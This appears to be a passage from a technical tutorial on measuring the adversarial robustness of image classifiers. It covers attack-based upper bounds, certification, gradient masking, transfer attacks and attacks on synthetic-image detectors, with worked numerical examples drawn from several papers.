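Suppose a tester has $n$ images and a fixed budget. Let $v_i = 1$ if some allowed perturbation makes the classifier get image $i$ wrong, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. Let $a_i = 1$ if a particular attack finds such a perturbation. An attack can't find a perturbation that doesn't exist, so $a_i \leq v_i$ for every image, and

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \;\;\leq\;\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

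No attack that respects the budget, learned or not, can beat the best perturbation for each input. A learned attack can still beat PGD, because PGD only searches for that perturbation and may not find it.

For example, take 1,000 images that a classifier gets right before any attack. A challenger fools it on 300 of them and PGD on 520, with 280 in common:

| | PGD succeeds | PGD fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
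| Challenger succeeds | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Challenger fails | 240 | 460 | 700 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% under the challenger and 48% under PGD. At least one attack succeeds on $300 + 520 - 280 = 540$ images, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 46%. The tester should count image by image, because neither the average nor the lower of the two accuracies uses all the evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also scores each image by its worst result across several attacks. This is especially important because a classifier hardened against one class of attack may fail against another.

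Robust accuracy also depends on whether the denominator includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack. If the full test set had 1,050 images and the classifier got 50 wrong before the attack, robust accuracy on the full set would be at most $460/1{,}050$, or 43.8%.

The 20 images in the top right show that PGD missed some failures. Anyone can check this without trusting the challenger by running the 20 altered images through the classifier and measuring the changes. The tester would next run PGD on those images with more steps and more random starts. If PGD then succeeds, the first run was too short, but if it still fails, the gradients may be misleading.

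The challenger's amortization gap, measured here in errors instead of loss, is at least 24 percentage points. Allowed perturbations that cause errors exist for at least 540 images, and the challenger found them for 300, which leaves the 240 images in the bottom left. The size of the gap can't be calculated from PGD's score alone, which may even be worse than the challenger's, just as PGD scored worse than AdvGAN against a hardened MNIST classifier in 2018.

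### Lower bounds from certification

Certification gives a lower bound on the same quantity by proving, for individual images, that no allowed perturbation can change the answer. This is easy for a linear classifier because an attacker can lower its score by at most $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The answer is safe if the classifier's lead is larger than that. If the absolute weights add up to 50 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score can fall by at most about 1.57, so an image with a lead of 2 is certified.

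Because a deep network has no such formula, a verifier calculates how far each layer's values could move and uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's. The ranges usually include combinations of values that no real perturbation can produce, so the verifier may fail to certify an image that is safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and takes a vote on the label. If the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

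$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, not the original one. It also holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of certainty, because the tester has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of votes.

Suppose a verifier certifies 310 of the 1,000 images in the example. Robust accuracy is then between 31% and 46%, and the challenger's amortization gap is between 24 and 39 points. Narrowing these ranges would require a better attack or a better proof for the remaining 150 images. Certificates can also be wrong if the verifier has bugs, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers.

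### Putting a penalized challenger on the same scale

The upper bound holds only if every perturbation stays within the budget. A challenger trained with a soft penalty can exceed the budget on some images, so its raw success rate can't be used in the comparison. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the tester first has to clip each pixel's change to the budget and then run the classifier again. If the challenger fools the classifier on 600 images before clipping and 300 afterwards, only the 300 count towards the bound.

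Projection makes the figure valid but not entirely fair, because the challenger learned to make large changes where they helped. A challenger trained with the cap from the start might fool the classifier on more than 300 images. The lens's gains over FGSM can't be compared with this figure because they concern how useful features are, not accuracy under attack.

The type of limit can reverse a ranking, as Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, found for attacks that change only a small share of the pixels. Papers on trained generators usually report the average share over all images, which lets a generator spend more on difficult images. Song and Jung built every attack against a ResNet-50 and tested it on ten other classifiers, first with the average near 10% and then with a strict limit of 10% for each image. The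 figures are average success rates over the ten classifiers:

| Attack | Type | Average near 10% | At most 10% in each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | Trained generator | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| TSAA | Trained generator | 16.4% | 6.4% |
| PGD₀ | Per-input search | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| sPGD | Per-input search | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| GPG with feedback | Trained generator | 27.8% | 13.7% |
| TSAA with feedback | Trained generator | 26.7% | 15.7% |

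The first two generators beat the per-input searches on the average measure but lost to them on the strict one, because more than 60% of the generators' perturbations exceeded the limit. Song and Jung counted every such perturbation as a failure. This is harsher than projection, since some of the attacks might still have worked with a few pixels removed.

The last two rows use the researchers' own method, which raises the penalty on changed pixels after each pass through the training data if the average is above the target and lowers it if the average is below. This put both generators back ahead. GPG's lead over sPGD is only about 0.1 points, however, and sPGD was tested on a sample of 5,000 images. The method didn't help a third generator, and all the results come from one source classifier and one target share.

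### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients are useless to an attacker even though there are still plenty of damaging perturbations nearby. A simple way to produce it is to multiply all of a classifier's scores by 100. The highest score stays the highest, so no answer changes. Suppose the correct label originally scored 4 and two other labels scored 2 and 0. Multiplying the scores shrinks the pull on the correct label's score, $1-p$, from about 0.13 to about $e^{-200}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the classifier looks perfectly robust.

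AutoAttack's second attack guards against this problem. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-(4-2)/(4-0) = -0.5$, and multiplying every score by 100 leaves it the same.

A challenger trained through the target has the same weakness as PGD, because its learning signal contains the same gradient. If that gradient is zero, the challenger learns nothing, and its failure can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier is sound. So when PGD and a challenger both fail, the two results are not independent. If the gradients are useful on only some images, a challenger can learn a perturbation from those images and apply it to the rest, which may be how it succeeds where PGD fails.

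Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning: the network guesses a label, gets a reward if the guess is right, and sometimes guesses at random. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after ordinary training, and lost only 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. But adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still worked well on the new ones, so damaging perturbations existed and PGD was failing to find them.

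Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that are smaller and change direction unpredictably. The change in direction probably matters more, since the usual form of PGD uses only the gradient's sign. They found that reinforcement learning was more useful when combined with adversarial training. Under APGD-CE, the combination was 36.27% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone.

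A tester should suspect masked gradients if an attack that doesn't use gradients does more damage than PGD, if an attack transferred from a different classifier does more damage than a direct one, or if many small steps do less damage than one large step. The last happened in one of *GENADA*'s time-series experiments.

Passing AutoAttack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust either. Talluri cites a later attack, designed for cases where one part of the loss outweighs another, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended classifiers. The leaderboard's figures are also upper bounds on robustness.

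### Testing through a surrogate

Success on a surrogate is a poor guide to success on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compared many attacks under one set of conditions: 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255, which is four times the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet. These are success rates for four of its per-input attacks, averaged over the targets in each group:

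| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other ordinary classifiers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 71.7% | 56.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on all twelve other targets, apparently because the extra steps exploited details that only the surrogate had. Momentum, which carries part of each previous step into the next, more than made up for this loss. GRA, one of the stronger methods in the comparison, did far better than momentum.

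The choice of attack can therefore change how robust the same target appears. With the same surrogate and budget, one vision transformer misclassified 7.5% of the images under the plain ten-step attack and 46.3% under GRA, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

The success rates also include images that the target gets wrong even without an attack. This probably explains why every weak attack scored close to 40% against the adversarially trained classifier. Song and Jung avoid the problem by counting only images that the target gets right before the attack.

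The benchmark also showed that some of the many methods it reviewed failed to beat established baselines under equal conditions. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of better transfer that were tested only under a paper's own settings.

### A learned attack on detectors of synthetic images

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) compared a learned attack called Tricker with two per-input attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, on speed, transfer and the effect of image compression. They tested four detectors, classifiers that label an image as real or machine-made, on pictures from five image generators. They measured each attack's success by recall, the share of machine-made images that a detector still identifies, so lower recall means a more successful attack.

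Average recall was about 90% before any attack. When the attacker had full access to the detector, recall fell to 0.71% under Tricker, 1.56% under MIG, 0.35% under MuMoDIG and 2.9% under PGD. All of the recall left under PGD came from one detector, RINE, which must have averaged about 11.6% recall under that attack but was completely fooled by Tricker.

Tricker, a learned attack, seems to have found failures that PGD missed, but it worked under different limits. The three per-input attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Tricker was penalized for its average change but had no such cap. Its average change was about the same size as MuMoDIG's, but some of its images had visible rings or over-bright patches. Awad and colleagues don't report results with Tricker's changes projected to fit the cap, so it is unclear how many of its attacks would still succeed.

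The speed results are easier to interpret. Tricker needed about 13 milliseconds per image after training. The number of images at which it becomes the faster choice overall is

$$N = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time per image for the other attack} - \text{time per image for Tricker}}$$

For the D³ detector, training took about 9,580 seconds and MIG needed 15.78 seconds per image, which gives 608 images. The full results were:

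| Detector | Tricker's training | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

A learned attack saves the most time when the target's gradients are slow to compute and the test set is large. With 2,000 test images, Tricker would take less time than MuMoDIG on only one of the four detectors.

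Tricker transferred unevenly between detectors. When Awad and colleagues trained it against RINE and tested it on GramNet, with pictures from image generators it had not trained on, recall fell to 6.20%. In the other direction, recall was 96.36%, about the same as with no attack. The per-input attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, transferred better on average, with recall of 45.8% and 51.1% across all pairs of different detectors, compared with 68.0% under Tricker. Tricker usually still worked on pictures from a new image generator when the detector stayed the same.

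Tricker's effect also weakened when the researchers compressed the altered images as JPEG files, as many websites do. With full access, average recall rose from 0.71% to 32.15%, whereas it stayed at 0.46% for MIG and 2.78% for MuMoDIG. These averages partly reflect the compression itself, which cut GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48% without any attack. On the other three detectors, average recall after compression was 73.3% without an attack, 42.8% with Tricker and 0.6% with MIG.

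After compression, Tricker also added almost nothing, on average, to the effect of compression alone on detectors it had not trained against. Average recall with Tricker was 54.78%, lower than the 68.0% before compression, but the control, compression without any attack, gave 55.07%.

### Random disturbances instead of the worst case

Robust accuracy treats an image as a failure if even one allowed perturbation fools the classifier, however unlikely that perturbation is to occur by chance. Probabilistic robustness measures how often random perturbations leave the answer correct. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a distribution $D$ of perturbations, it is

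$$\Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[\,c(x + \delta) = y\,\big]$$

where $c$ gives the classifier's answer. An image for which one perturbation in a million is harmful scores 0.999999 on this measure and zero on the worst-case one.

Testers can estimate this probability by sampling. If 3,000 random perturbations cause no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate for that image is below 0.1%. The result applies only to the distribution they sampled from. For example, testing with uniform pixel noise gives them little information about how the classifier performs in fog.

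A challenger searches for harmful perturbations instead of sampling them at random, so its success rate doesn't estimate probabilistic robustness. The noise generators of Rusak and colleagues combine search with random sampling. They search for the most harmful noise distribution, then sample from it independently of the image.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on worst-case and probabilistic robustness, using 229 classifiers and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both more than methods designed for random perturbations did. Those methods kept a higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but their worst-case robustness was lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness too, whereas training for probabilistic robustness does not generally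 provide worst-case robustness. A classifier that scores well under random noise therefore still needs to be tested with an attack.

### Choosing a test

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Suitable test | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|
| How many inputs could an attacker with full access spoil within a fixed budget? | AutoAttack, plus an attack adapted to any unusual defence | An upper bound on robust accuracy |
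| For how many inputs is every allowed change harmless? | Certification | A lower bound on robust accuracy |
| Did the standard attacks miss anything? | A challenger with the same cap, compared image by image | Extra failures, which lower the upper bound |
| What does the classifier rely on? | A challenger, followed by direct changes to the suspected feature | A dependency that other people can test |
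| Could someone without access to the classifier fool it? | Several transfer attacks, and attacks that only send queries | Successes that prove a risk, and failures that prove little |
| How often would ordinary disturbances cause errors? | Random sampling from realistic disturbances | An error rate for that distribution |

A classifier that does well on one of these questions may do badly on another. In the hospital case, if the scanner's label is white on a black background, erasing it means changing pixels by up to 255 grey levels, and changes within the usual limit of 8 leave it readable. A classifier could therefore lead a robustness ranking for chest X-rays, if there were one, and still diagnose pneumonia from the label. The retrained classifier no longer needs the label, but nothing in its retraining protects it from small perturbations, and its accuracy under AutoAttack could well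 be close to zero.
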